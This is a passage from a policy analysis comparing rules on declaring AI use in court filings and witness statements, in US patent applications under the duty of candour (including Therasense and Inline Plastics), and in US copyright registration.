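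Courts also have more people with a reason to check references than journals do. Reviewers gain nothing from finding an invented reference, but a lawyer who finds one in an opponent's brief can embarrass the opponent and perhaps win the point. Diner said the Federal Court expected opposing counsel to do most of the checking. Opposing counsel have the same motive to check under either kind of rule.

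A certificate's value still depends on how well others can test it. An opponent can quickly show that a case does not exist. It takes longer to show that a real case doesn't support the proposition it is cited for, and the two sides may disagree about that even when no AI is involved. One lawyer facing sanctions in a Connecticut trademark dispute between taco restaurants wrote that verification "requires that every quoted passage be exact", along with every paraphrase of the law. That is a good standard, but opponents will rarely be able to prove that a lawyer didn't check the paraphrases.

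Lawyers who file several documents a week may also start signing a standard certificate automatically, in which case it may not make them check their work. The certificate would still help a court assign blame afterwards, but whether it prevents errors depends on how often judges punish false certificates.

### Who formed the words

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, took a different approach in its final report in October 2026. It proposed requiring declarations about AI from witnesses and experts, but not from lawyers who write arguments.

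The Council's interim report proposed that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in a document if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for it. A declaration would force courts to settle which uses count, just as AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software and lawyers are finding it harder to tell when they have used it. The Council also worried that declarations would prompt more questions in court and add to delays, and that requiring lawyers to name the tool might suggest that responsibility had shifted from the lawyer to the software. The final report kept this position. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, the final report rejected both a general declaration for lawyers and a general duty to name tools.

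A judge can test a legal argument against the statute and the cases, whoever wrote it. A witness statement is different because it is supposed to tell the judge what one person remembers, and its wording shows how clearly they remember it. Suppose a witness tells a solicitor, "I think the van was going a bit fast," and a chatbot turns this into "The van was travelling at excessive speed." The new sentence contains no invented citation, and the witness might readily sign it. But it omits the witness's doubt, which the judge needs to know about when deciding how far to rely on the witness.

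Under English rules, a witness statement should already be in the witness's own words where practicable. In the Business and Property Courts, lawyers preparing a trial statement should avoid leading questions, and their draft should not go beyond the record or notes of what the witness told them. The interim report proposed requiring lawyers to declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial statement, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. Lawyers could still use AI for transcription.

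The final version is looser. Witnesses of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statement, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The working group stressed that it was concerned with the result of the use, not the use itself. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, adds that the declaration would not rule out any particular tool. Using a chatbot to tidy a sentence without changing its meaning would have breached the earlier wording but may be acceptable under the later one, though somebody now has to judge whether the meaning changed.

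The interim proposal had the lawyer sign the declaration, whereas Carolino describes one signed by the witness, who may not know what software turned the interview into a draft. An honest witness could then sign a false declaration. The interim report also conceded that AI-prepared statements could mislead unless lawyers must keep notes or recordings of the interview. If there is no recording to check the wording against, the opponent's best chance is to question the witness at trial about phrases that don't sound like their own.

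Experts would face a different duty, because AI may have a proper place in their work. They would have to declare when AI had generated or influenced the substance of a report, in enough detail for opponents and the court to test the evidence. If an expert uses AI to analyse thousands of documents without disclosing it, the other side cannot ask what the AI might have missed. The interim report cites a survey by the training company Bond Solon in which 20% of 525 respondents had used AI in their role as expert witnesses. It also cites an American case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally gave the court misinformation.

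These are recommendations, and the committee that writes England's civil procedure rules still has to act on them. At least one judge has already given an instruction in line with the Council's proposals, as *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, already makes a similar distinction. The interim report describes a practice note that requires affidavits and witness statements to state that AI did not generate their content. Lawyers who use AI to prepare written arguments must verify in the document that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant. This requirement reveals the use of AI in arguments, which the English proposal would not do.

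The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers opposed requiring declarations even for witness statements. It told the Council that the idea was contrary to Britain's pro-innovation approach and would reduce efficiency, according to Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*. It also warned of the costs and delays of satellite litigation, meaning side disputes about how somebody prepared a document. The warning is plausible, since two sides could argue at length over the word "influenced". But the association represents lawyers who would have to comply, and the narrower wording of the final report addresses part of its complaint.

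### What opponents gain from a declaration

The best case for declarations in legal arguments is that they show opponents which passages to check. Crampton said that without one, the other side may assume that a case cited by a lawyer exists and "says what it says". A declaration that names paragraphs 20 to 30 could save an opponent from checking a hundred others. Lawyers already owe duties to the court, but people representing themselves do not. The Federal Court thought it unfair to place special AI duties only on self-represented people, so it gave everyone the same rule.

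This argument holds only if most AI users declare. If they did, an opponent could treat a document without a declaration as lower risk. With three or four declarations a year, an opponent can't safely do that and still has to check everything.

Even with high compliance, declarations would not help opponents choose which filings to check for long. If most lawyers use AI to draft, most filings will carry a declaration and opponents will again have to check nearly everything. Declarations are most informative when a minority of filings are drafted with AI and nearly all of those are declared. Canada may have met the first condition when it issued its notice, but it never came close to the second. Checking is also getting easier, because software can already look up a document's references in bulk, as the ICLR organisers did with submitted papers, although a person still has to examine the false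 alarms.

Judges can get some of the benefit of mandatory declarations by asking about AI use in individual cases. Under October 2025 guidance for English judges, lawyers who use AI responsibly generally have no reason to mention it, but judges may sometimes need to ask individual lawyers to confirm that they have verified AI-assisted research. Singapore's courts don't require declarations upfront either, but may ask a filer to declare that any AI use complied with their guidance. Judges ask people whose documents have already raised doubts, so the answers are likely to matter. Lawyers who did the checking can say so without having disclosed their AI use in every filing.

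These rules are hardest to apply to people without a lawyer. The Council notes that a chatbot may be their only source of advice, and that they rarely have the skills to check its answers about the law. A certificate would therefore require them to promise checks they may be unable to do. A declaration would at least warn the judge, though the Council expects some litigants to ignore the requirement. In its final report, the Council calls for urgent guidance on AI use by these litigants.

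### Whether the rules reduce invented citations

Neither Henderson nor the Council's interim report cites a study showing that either kind of rule reduces invented citations. The most relevant evidence comes from Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant who tracks court cases involving such citations around the world. He has found that they decreased in 2026. Henderson reports that Charlotin attributes the decrease to greater awareness of the problem and better language models.

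The rules may have raised lawyers' awareness, since a lawyer who must certify every citation has at least heard that AI invents them. Sanctions and embarrassing news stories may have raised it too. But the fall was worldwide, including in courts with no special rule, and better models would reduce invented citations even if lawyers were as careless as before. The newest rules came too late to explain much of the fall. Connecticut's took effect halfway through the year, and the Tenth Circuit announced its own in late November, after Charlotin had reported the decline.

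A count of cases can also mislead, because it depends on opponents noticing a false citation and on courts recording it. If judges grew tired of writing about invented cases, the count would fall even if the briefs had not improved. There is no particular sign that this happened, and easier checking should have raised the count.

The earlier record contains little evidence that the rules worked, but it doesn't prove that they failed. Law360 reported that fake citations persisted after two years of judges' orders. AI use was growing quickly over the same period, so the number of bad filings could have risen even if the rules made the people who read them more careful.

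American federal courts would be a good place to test the effects of these requirements. Judges in the same courthouse often have different orders on AI, and courts commonly assign cases to judges at random. A researcher could use software to look up every citation in briefs filed before judges who require a certificate, judges who require a declaration, and judges who require neither. If certificates make lawyers check, fewer of the citations in the first group should be invented. The lookup would also catch false citations that no opponent or judge had noticed, which a count of reported cases would miss.

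## US patents: the duty of candour and its penalty

US patent applicants had to disclose facts that counted against them decades before anyone had to declare AI use. They must tell the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) everything they know that bears on whether they deserve a patent. If they deliberately hide something important, a court can make the patent unenforceable. Patents therefore show how a very large S in the cost model affects honesty.

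A patent gives its owner the right to sue anyone who makes, sells or uses an invention. Its claims, a numbered list of definitions, set the limits of that right. Before granting a patent, an examiner compares each claim with the prior art (earlier patents, publications and products) to check that it is new and not obvious. The applicant may know this prior art better than the examiner, and no opponent is involved to point out what the applicant has left out.

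### A duty that competitors enforce

The duty comes from Rule 56, a regulation that requires everyone closely involved in an application, including the inventors and their lawyers, to deal with the patent office in candour and good faith. They must disclose any material information they know of. The rule dates from 1949, when its standard was fraud. Under the current wording, from 1992, information is material if it makes a claim look unpatentable, alone or combined with other information, or if it contradicts an argument the applicant makes to the office. Applicants don't have to disclose information that repeats what the examiner already has.

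The patent office leaves most enforcement of the duty of candour to private companies. A company accused of infringing a patent can defend itself by proving that the applicant deceived the office, a defence known as inequitable conduct. Rantanen (2013) points out in *Recalibrating Our Empirical Understanding of Inequitable Conduct* that under most other rules about dealing honestly with the government, the government itself imposes the consequences.

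A company accused of infringing a patent has far more reason to investigate than a journal editor does, and far more power. It may have millions of dollars at stake, and it can demand internal documents and question the inventors under oath. But it will investigate only if the patent owner accuses it, so applicants who hide something and never enforce the patent will probably never be investigated. Rantanen adds that the worst cases may end in settlements that keep the facts secret.

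Chief Judge Rader's opinion in *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011) traces the defence to three Supreme Court cases between 1933 and 1945, all involving outright fraud. In *Hazel-Atlas*, a patent applicant's lawyers wrote an article praising the invention, had a well-known expert sign it as his own, and submitted it to the patent office as evidence. In another case, the patent owner had paid a witness to sign a false affidavit, and in the third, the owner had covered up perjury. The Supreme Court held that the owners should lose their lawsuits. Later courts extended the defence to cover applicants who had merely failed to mention something, and raised the penalty from losing the lawsuit to losing the ability to enforce the patent at all.

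Judges have called that penalty the "atomic bomb" of patent law. Deception about a single claim makes every claim in the patent unenforceable, and the owner can't fix this by going back to the patent office. Related patents can become unenforceable too. The owner may also have to pay the other side's legal fees and face antitrust claims for triple damages.

### Nine hundred references with no guide to them

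For much of the period before 2011, courts applied this penalty under vague and lenient standards of proof. In the 1980s, the Federal Circuit, which hears all American patent appeals, treated information as material if a reasonable examiner would probably have considered it important. It sometimes accepted negligence as proof of intent. It also used a "sliding scale", on which strong evidence of materiality could make up for weak evidence of intent, and vice versa. A client could therefore lose a patent if its lawyer honestly thought a document irrelevant and a judge later disagreed.

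Lawyers protected themselves by disclosing nearly everything. Rader cites a government brief about a submission of 900 references, with no indication of which were most relevant. Another brief described an 18-page list of references. A salesman might over-disclose like this deliberately, but here fear could lead even honest applicants to do it.

Applicants also tended not to explain why a reference mattered. *The Case for Eliminating Patent Law's Inequitable Conduct Defense*, which argues for abolishing the doctrine, says applicants worried that any explanation would give a future opponent something to attack. It adds that many examiners may have started ignoring applicants' lists and doing their own searches. If so, the threat of punishment left examiners with less usable information from applicants, who knew the most.

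The cost model explains why the lists grew so long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patent is worth $10 million and adding one reference to the list costs $20 of a clerk's time. Adding the reference makes sense if leaving it out has more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of destroying the patent. Almost any document on the same subject meets that threshold. D is close to zero for a marginal reference, so a large S leads applicants to list all of them.

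The calculation is very different for a document that would defeat the whole application. An applicant who hides it and gets caught loses a patent they would not have received if they had disclosed it. They end up in mostly the same position either way, apart from legal fees, years of undeserved profits and any damage to related patents. The penalty is therefore a weaker deterrent than it looks when the hidden fact is decisive, and a much stronger one when applicants have many good claims and are hiding a problem with one of them.

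Flooding is common enough to distort the statistics on patents. *Patent citations reexamined* traces a dramatic increase in citations to a small share of patents. Fewer than 5% of patents, those with more than 100 references each, supply 46.8% of all references, so on average they cite at least 16 times as many documents as the rest. *Rethinking Patent Citations* (2016), a post on the patent law blog Written Description, describes research which found that the patents that cite the most refer to documents far from their own technology, and calls these references "filler". Most applicants do not flood the office, however, so the severe penalty can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the applicants who expect to sue are the most careful to protect themselves.

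### The Therasense case

The Federal Circuit tried to fix these problems in 2011, in a case about the disposable strips that people with diabetes use to measure their blood sugar. The patent, owned by Abbott, claimed a sensor that could test whole blood without a protective membrane over its electrode. Examiners repeatedly rejected the 1984 application over 13 years, often because an older Abbott patent described a membrane used "optionally, but preferably when being used on live blood", meaning blood still inside the body. That wording suggested that a strip testing a drop of drawn blood could work without a membrane, which was supposed to be the new idea.

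In 1997 Abbott's lawyer, Lawrence Pope, argued that specialists would not have read the sentence that way. He said they would have believed that whole blood required a membrane and dismissed the word "optionally" as patent phraseology. The examiner asked for sworn evidence, and Abbott's research director, Gordon Sanghera, supplied a declaration supporting Pope. The examiner then allowed the patent.

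A few years earlier, Abbott's European lawyers had said the opposite about the same sentence in briefs to the European Patent Office. They had called the sentence "unequivocally clear" and explained that the membrane was optional. Pope and Sanghera knew about those briefs and chose not to give them to the American examiner.

In 2008 a trial judge held the patent unenforceable. Abbott appealed, and a six-judge majority of the Federal Circuit, led by Rader, rewrote the test.

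To prove intent, a challenger must now show that the applicant knew of the information, knew that it was material, and deliberately withheld it. Carelessness is not enough. The evidence must be clear and convincing, which is a higher standard than more likely than not. A judge may infer intent from circumstances, because people rarely write down a plan to deceive, but deception must be "the single most reasonable inference". If an innocent explanation is just as reasonable, the challenge fails. The applicant doesn't have to offer an explanation until the challenger has produced enough evidence of deceit.

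The majority also abolished the sliding scale, so a judge must weigh intent separately and cannot conclude that an applicant meant to deceive simply because the missing document was important.

The court adopted a "but-for" test for materiality, under which withheld information is material only if the office would have refused a claim had it known. The challenger needs to show this only on the balance of probabilities. Rader reasoned that an applicant gains no advantage by hiding something that would not have changed the result, so destroying the patent would be disproportionate.

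The court makes an exception for "affirmative egregious misconduct", such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit. It treats such misconduct as material even if the applicant would have got the patent anyway, because people are unlikely to go to such lengths unless they expect the lie to affect the decision. Merely failing to disclose prior art never falls under the exception, so American patent law punishes a serious lie more readily than silence about the same fact.

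### The argument over materiality

Four judges dissented, led by William Bryson. They agreed with the majority about intent and the sliding scale, but wanted courts to keep using Rule 56's definition of materiality. The trial judge's second ruling in the case, *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (Alsup, 2012), summarises their reasons, which were that the USPTO knows best what its examiners need and that applicants need stricter policing because nobody argues against them. The dissenters thought the new test "comes close to abolishing" the doctrine. The USPTO also wanted to keep its own definition. The eleventh judge, Kathleen O'Malley, agreed with parts of the majority's decision but would have let trial judges punish a wider range of misconduct.

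The majority's best argument is that losing an entire patent is too harsh a penalty for an omission that made no difference. A low threshold had also given lawyers a reason to send examiners too many documents. The dissent is more convincing about what examiners need, because they have to see a document before they can decide whether it changes anything, and a but-for test lets the applicant decide for them.

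Rule 56 still sets the wider duty, so applicants can now break the rule without risking the penalty. In Alsup's example, a lawyer can escape it after knowingly withholding a document that contradicts the lawyer's own argument to the patent office, even if the lawyer hopes that hiding it will help, provided the lawyer doesn't know that the document would lead to a rejection.

Alsup reconsidered the evidence under the stricter test and again ruled against Abbott, finding inequitable conduct. The examiner had already identified the troublesome sentence and was "completely dependent" on Pope and Sanghera to describe it accurately. Alsup concluded that the European briefs would have shown that their account was false, and that the examiner would have kept rejecting the application, as the office had for 13 years.

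### How often companies raise the defence and win

The majority justified its changes partly by claiming that accusations had become a "plague". It cited an estimate that 80% of infringement cases included one. Rantanen traced this number to a 1988 position paper by a committee of patent lawyers. The paper contained no data to support it.

The court's other source was a 2009 study by Christian Mammen, which found the defence in 4% of patent cases filed in 2000 and about 40% by 2008. Rantanen calls an increase that large implausible and thinks a modest rise is more likely. He searched defendants' answers to patent lawsuits and found the term "inequitable conduct" in 41% of the cases with an answer in 2008 and 21% in 2012. The legal data company Lex Machina found the defence in 3,033 of 13,786 infringement cases (22%) between January 2005 and May 2010. That share is lower than Rantanen's for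 2008 partly because it includes cases in which the defendant never filed an answer.

Few accusations ended in a Federal Circuit finding of inequitable conduct. Rantanen cites *The Federal Circuit and Inequitable Conduct* (Petherbridge, Rantanen and Mojibi, 2011), which reports about 2.5 such findings a year between 1983 and 2010. In 2007, by Mammen's count, defendants raised the defence in 1,148 new cases, and the Federal Circuit upheld it in five older ones. The ratio is not a success rate, because the great majority of patent cases settle. The small number of findings is also weak evidence of how many applicants are honest, because it could mean that few cheat, that cheating is hard to prove, or that patent owners settle when they are about to be exposed.

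In *The Exergen and Therasense Effects*, a 2014 comment in the Stanford Law Review, Swanson measured how often defendants raised and proved the defence before and after the Federal Circuit tightened the rules. Swanson argues that the court exaggerated how often companies used the defence as a tactic, because both studies it relied on are deeply flawed. Swanson also thinks *Therasense* was probably unnecessary, because *Exergen* had already dealt with weak accusations in 2009 by requiring accusers to identify who deceived the office, about what, when, where and how.

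The timing of Rantanen's figures is consistent with Swanson's argument but can't prove it, because the drop from 41% to 21% spans both rulings and either could have caused most of it. Swanson would return to Rule 56's definition of materiality, whereas *The Case for Eliminating Patent Law's Inequitable Conduct Defense* would abolish the defence because it makes litigation slower and more expensive. That article cites later figures from Rantanen and Petherbridge, in which the share of cases with the defence ranged from 20% to 40% over about fifteen years. Even at 20%, applicants still have reason to expect an accusation if they sue.

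The best evidence in favour of the doctrine comes from another study by Petherbridge, Rantanen and R. Polk Wagner. They compared patents that courts had found unenforceable with several other groups, including patents that courts had found invalid and patents that had never been in court. The unenforceable patents had taken longer to get through the patent office and had disclosed less prior art. They concluded that the doctrine probably works better than its critics believe, because it catches applicants who behaved in risky ways.

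Part of that result is to be expected, since courts often find inequitable conduct because an applicant left out prior art, and such patents would tend to list less of it. The comparison still counts against the fear that courts were punishing applicants at random. But it also gives a cautious lawyer another reason to cite everything, since courts were less likely to strike down patents with long lists.

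### Whether the flood of references receded

Rader hoped that a stricter materiality test would reduce over-disclosure. The Federal Circuit had already tried raising the standard for intent in 1988, but by his own account that reduced neither the number of accusations nor the large number of marginal references.

The 2011 ruling may not have done much better. *When Disclosing Less Can Help You Out*, an article by the patent law firm Leydig, reports that lawyers have continued to disclose too much. Accusing an applicant of hiding a reference is still fairly easy, even if winning is much harder. Courts also tend to give applicants the benefit of the doubt when they are accused of burying an important document in a long list, so a lawyer risks more by leaving a document out than by burying it.

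This is one firm's description of the profession, and it contains no count. *Patent citations reexamined* documents the flooding but does not test whether *Therasense* changed it. Testing that would require comparing the number of references per application before and after May 2011, ideally separating applicants who often go to court from those who never do.

The invented example of a $10 million patent suggests why the ruling might have had little effect. Suppose that before the ruling, leaving out a marginal reference carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the patent, an expected loss of $1,000. If the stricter test made that ten times less likely, the expected loss would fall to $100, which is still more than the $20 it costs to add the reference. A fee for each extra reference, or a limit on their number, would change the lawyer's decision more directly.

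### How hard it is to prove intent

A February 2026 case illustrates the new standard for intent. Tenaris, a steel tubing maker, did not give the patent office documents about an earlier product whose carbon content overlapped with what the company later claimed in its patents. Crouch (2026) reports in *Not So Sure* that an inventor had written to the company's lawyer, "I am not sure it is a good idea to disclose this document." The trial judge called this rare direct evidence of an intent to defraud and found inequitable conduct without holding a trial.

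The Federal Circuit vacated that judgment. A competitor, Global Tubing, had obtained the note during the lawsuit (Alston & Bird, *Patent Case Summaries*, 2026). The decision did not clear Tenaris, but it means that even a note like this does not settle the question before trial, because the inventor could have been worried about the patent or about something innocent, such as revealing a trade secret. In most fields, an editor or judge investigating undeclared AI use will have no evidence nearly as incriminating.

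Accusers still win some cases. Wilson Sonsini's *Inventor's Failure to Provide Material Information to the USPTO* (2025) describes an August 2025 ruling that made a biotechnology company's patent unenforceable. That November, a magistrate judge recommended a finding of inequitable conduct against an inventor over how he had revived a patent application. According to Patterson Belknap's *Naughty or Nice?*, one reason was that drug use had not incapacitated him for the whole delay.

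### What the office asks about AI

The USPTO does not routinely ask applicants about AI use, unlike the Copyright Office, which asks them to declare AI-generated material. Patent applicants must name the inventors, and each inventor must sign an oath or declaration stating that they believe they are an original inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human being can be an inventor. It did not decide how to treat inventions that people make with AI's help.

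USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), issued in February 2024, required that at least one person had contributed significantly to every claim. Examiners would judge this by the test that courts apply when several people invent something together, even if only one person had worked with the AI. Giving an AI a problem to solve might not be enough, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be. Recognising that an AI's output was a good invention did not necessarily make someone its inventor, although conducting a successful experiment with that output sometimes might.

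The 2024 guidance connected this to Rule 56. Applicants had to disclose information suggesting that a named inventor had not contributed significantly because an AI had done the work credited to that person. But the office said that applicants would "rarely need to submit" information about inventorship. National Law Review's *AI-Assisted Inventions* called the guidance ambivalent and concluded that it was too early to say whether applicants had a duty to disclose AI contributions.

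Two other parts of the guidance could have brought out more information. Examiners with reason to doubt an inventor's contribution could ask about it, even if the answer might not be material under Rule 56. Lawyers also had to make reasonable inquiries before filing, which the office suggested could include asking inventors whether and how they had used AI. Rule 11 imposes the same duty on people who sign court filings. The duty resembles a certification of checking, because the lawyer who signs vouches for having made an inquiry, whether or not the inventors used AI.

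In November 2025 the office withdrew this guidance. Its replacement, USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, software and research databases, even though they may "generate ideas". The test for joint inventors now applies only among people. When one person works with an AI, examiners ask only whether that person conceived the invention, which means having "a specific, settled idea" of it rather than a general goal or research plan.

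The new guidance doesn't discuss a duty to disclose AI contributions or suggest that lawyers ask about them. It repeats that the office presumes the named inventors are the right ones. Rule 56 has not changed, so applicants who know that no human conceived a claim probably still have to disclose that, although no official document spells this out any longer.

It is also less clear how an applicant would know whether a person conceived the invention. Suppose an AI proposes a complete invention, and a chemist reads the proposal and understands every detail. The chemist now has a specific, settled idea of the invention. One could argue that this satisfies the 2025 guidance, or that the chemist only learned the idea rather than conceived it. If a human colleague had supplied the proposal, the colleague would be the inventor. The guidance doesn't work through an example like this, and the courts,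 which are not bound by it, will ultimately decide.

### One coating and ten claims

Whether someone could lose a patent for hiding AI use depends on what the AI did. For example, a chemist might file a patent application with ten claims on a new ship coating, name herself as the only inventor, and not mention AI.

If she worked out the formula herself and used a chatbot to search the literature, choose test temperatures and draft the application, her silence is probably immaterial. The office would have granted the same ten claims had it known. Keeping quiet on purpose doesn't change this, because but-for materiality is a separate requirement. It would be riskier to swear in an affidavit that she had used no AI. A competitor could then argue that the false affidavit was egregious misconduct, which needs no proof that it changed the result.

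Now suppose she only typed in the problem, and the chatbot returned the finished formula and the other details in all ten claims. If a court decides that she did not conceive any of them, the concealed fact is decisive, because the office should have rejected the whole application. A competitor would still have to prove that she knew this and meant to deceive. She could reply that she honestly thought of the chatbot as a tool, as the office does, and the accusation fails if that explanation is as reasonable as deceit.

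The chemist's patent could fail even without a finding of inequitable conduct. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit confirmed that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid unless the owner can correct the error, and Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) warns that this could apply to inventions made with AI. If no human conceived the coating, the owner can't correct the error because there is nobody to add as an inventor. A competitor can argue this without proving what the chemist intended. Inequitable conduct therefore adds little to the case against her, much as a disclosure rule adds little to the case against a lawyer who cites a judgment that doesn't exist.

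The duty of candour makes the most difference if the chatbot conceived only one claim, say the seventh. If the chemist discloses this, she has to cancel or change that claim but can keep the other nine. If she knowingly hides it and a competitor proves it, she loses all ten. She therefore has a strong reason to be honest, provided she expects to enforce the patent and thinks somebody could find out. Her saved conversations with the chatbot might show where the seventh claim came from, and a competitor could ask for them in a lawsuit, as Global Tubing obtained the inventor's note.

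### Hidden human inventors as a precedent

The closest decided case, *Inline Plastics Corp. v. Lacerta Group, Inc*, concerns a company that concealed human contributors. Inline owned five patents on food containers with a plastic strip that customers must tear off to open them. It sued a competitor, Lacerta, which argued that Inline had left out the real inventors. Judge Guzman agreed with Lacerta in November 2025.

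In 2002 Inline hired a design firm, 4Sight, to develop ideas for new packaging. That October the firm delivered drawings of a container with a tear strip. None of the inventors Inline later named had begun work before November. In April 2003 Inline asked 4Sight to recommend a patent lawyer and then never contacted the firm about the project again. Three months later it filed an application that did not name the two 4Sight designers. The people Inline named signed declarations for the patents stating that they were the original inventors.

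Guzman found that the designers were joint inventors, and that leaving them out was material because naming the right inventors is a critical requirement for a patent. She inferred intent from the combination of dates that didn't fit Inline's story, the named inventors' conflicting accounts of who had thought of the strip, and evasive testimony from the executive behind the project. She found no reasonable innocent explanation, and ruled all five patents and the related ones unenforceable.

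Lacerta's second accusation failed in the same ruling. Inline had told the patent office that an older German patent described an aluminium container, although a better translation and other evidence suggested otherwise. Guzman was not convinced that this statement had changed the examiner's decision. She also thought Inline's lawyer might honestly have relied on a poor translation. The lawyer did not testify, so she had no direct evidence of what he believed.

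The record also shows that the office may do little with information about inventorship. While one of the patents was still under examination, Inline sent the office papers from another lawsuit, in which a different competitor claimed that 4Sight should have been named. Inline disputed this, and the examiner granted the patent. The accusation had an effect only when Lacerta had a chance to test it at trial.

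A court could apply the same reasoning to someone who takes credit for an AI's idea. The inventor's declaration would be false in the same way, and dated chat logs could serve the same purpose as 4Sight's drawings. But Inline could have told the truth and kept its patents by adding two names, whereas an applicant can't add an AI, because the office rejects every claim in an application that lists one as an inventor. An applicant who told the truth would lose the claim, so D is much higher than it was for Inline.

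No court appears to have ruled yet on whether concealing AI help is inequitable conduct. The lack of a ruling is weak evidence that applicants are being honest, because these cases take years to surface. Abbott made its misleading statements in 1997 and lost its patent at trial in 2008. Inline filed its first application in 2003, and the ruling about its inventors came 22 years later. If disputes about AI move at a similar pace, courts may not judge the inventions of the first chatbot users until well into the 2030s.

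## US copyright registration: declaring AI-generated material

The U.S. Copyright Office does not register AI-generated material. Since March 2023 it has required applicants to disclose such material so that the registration can exclude it. Applicants who disclose it therefore get a narrower registration than those who don't.

Copyright begins when the author creates the work, and registration is optional. But registration brings legal advantages, as Lauriat and Brauneis explain in *Cancelling Copyrights* (2026). The owner of an American work cannot sue for infringement without registering it. Owners who register early enough can also claim legal fees and statutory damages, which don't require proof of a financial loss, and courts presume that their copyright is valid.

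An applicant who hides AI material gains a certificate that other people will take seriously, even though the law still does not protect the material. In a California lawsuit, the company Ducky alleges that another firm registered 22 pieces of game artwork it had never owned, then used the registrations to extract licence fees and to ask app stores to remove the game. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) summarised these allegations when it advised the court. The dispute is about ownership rather than AI, but someone who had registered AI images as their own work could use the certificates in the same way.

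### What applicants must disclose

In March 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) issued guidance requiring applicants to disclose AI-generated content unless the amount is *de minimis*, meaning too slight to matter. They must also briefly explain what the human author contributed. Writing a prompt is not enough to make someone the author. The office compares prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist. A person who asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, for example, hasn't chosen the rhymes or the words.

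*Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), the transcript of a public U.S. Copyright Office webinar, explains that applicants must disclose AI material that would qualify for copyright if a human had made it. A novelist who gets plot ideas from a chatbot and then writes the book alone has nothing to disclose, and neither does a publisher who uses AI to check spelling and grammar. A children's author who got stuck six or seven times and had AI write two rhyming lines each time must disclose those lines.

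This threshold has a clearer purpose than most journals' rules, because the disclosed fact determines what the office will register. It is still hard for a layperson to apply, since even lawyers could argue about whether two rhyming lines are creative enough for copyright.

The office asks for very little detail. The children's author need only write "Some text generated by AI," and officials promised never to demand a spreadsheet of every AI use. An applicant with AI illustrations can tick "2D artwork" in the list of excluded material without mentioning AI. The office wants these general statements to warn courts and the public that the registration doesn't cover everything in the work, and they do that, but they are much less useful to someone who wants to know which lines of the children's book they may freely copy.

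Applicants can also avoid disclosure legally. Robert Kasunic, who directs the office's registration policy, advised authors to register their own work before adding AI material to it. A writer who uses AI to translate their Spanish book into English, for example, can register the Spanish text and not mention the translation. The writer loses little by doing this, because anyone who copies the English version will also infringe the Spanish one.

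### *Zarya of the Dawn*

The best-known omission came before the guidance. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, Kristina Kashtanova applied on 15 September 2022 to register *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book whose images came from the AI image generator Midjourney. The application named a human author and didn't mention AI. The office accepted the application as written and registered the whole book.

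The office says it asked for more information after Kashtanova announced on social media that it had registered AI artwork, while The Fashion Law attributes the request to media attention. In both accounts, publicity exposed the omission, rather than a check by the office.

In February 2023 the office decided to cancel the registration and replace it with a narrower one. The new registration covers Kashtanova's text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text and the AI artwork, as quoted in Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"*, but not the individual images. Kashtanova could therefore still sue someone who reprinted the book, but probably not someone who copied a single picture.

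Jason Allen also did not mention AI in his September 2022 application to register the picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The Copyright Office already knew about the picture because it had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. The office asked him to exclude the parts Midjourney had made and denied registration when he refused.

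Both artists applied before the office published its guidance and may not have realised that they should mention AI. Both works were also publicly known as AI art. An applicant who hides AI use from the office today will presumably not announce it on social media, so these two cases provide little evidence of the office's chance of catching such applicants.

### What the office checks

Examiners compare the application with the copy of the work that the applicant deposits. They can see whether the work is minimally creative and whether the names match, but Lauriat and Brauneis point out that examiners don't ordinarily investigate whether the applicant's statements are true. In its January 2026 brief against Allen, the U.S. Copyright Office likewise told the court that it relies on the information applicants submit. The 2023 guidance doesn't provide for audits.

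Some omissions are visible in the work itself. Before the guidance, a few applicants didn't disclose AI material on the form but named the AI tool in the title or acknowledgements. An examiner can ask about such a clue, but may have to accept the answer. In the game artwork dispute, an examiner noticed that a comment on the first applications referred to "the author's copyrights", although the company claimed to own them. The applicant replied that the artist had transferred the rights by written agreement, and the office registered the works. In later applications the applicant wrote "the owner's copyrights", and the office didn't need to ask again.

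Outsiders have no formal way to report a false registration. The office can cancel a registration if it learns of a serious error, but it rarely does so over authorship. Lauriat and Brauneis obtained records of all 52,008 cancellations between 1978 and June 2021, about one for every 450 registrations. Around 90% concerned unpaid fees or filing errors, such as registering a published work as unpublished. The office cancelled only 539 because the material could not be copyrighted, about one for every 43,000 registrations. These figures end before AI images became common, so they can't show how often the office now cancels registrations over AI.

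### Section 411(b) and honest mistakes

An applicant is more likely to face questions after suing somebody. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a court can disregard a registration that contains inaccurate information if the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known about the error. The court must ask the head of the office, the Register of Copyrights, whether the office would have refused.

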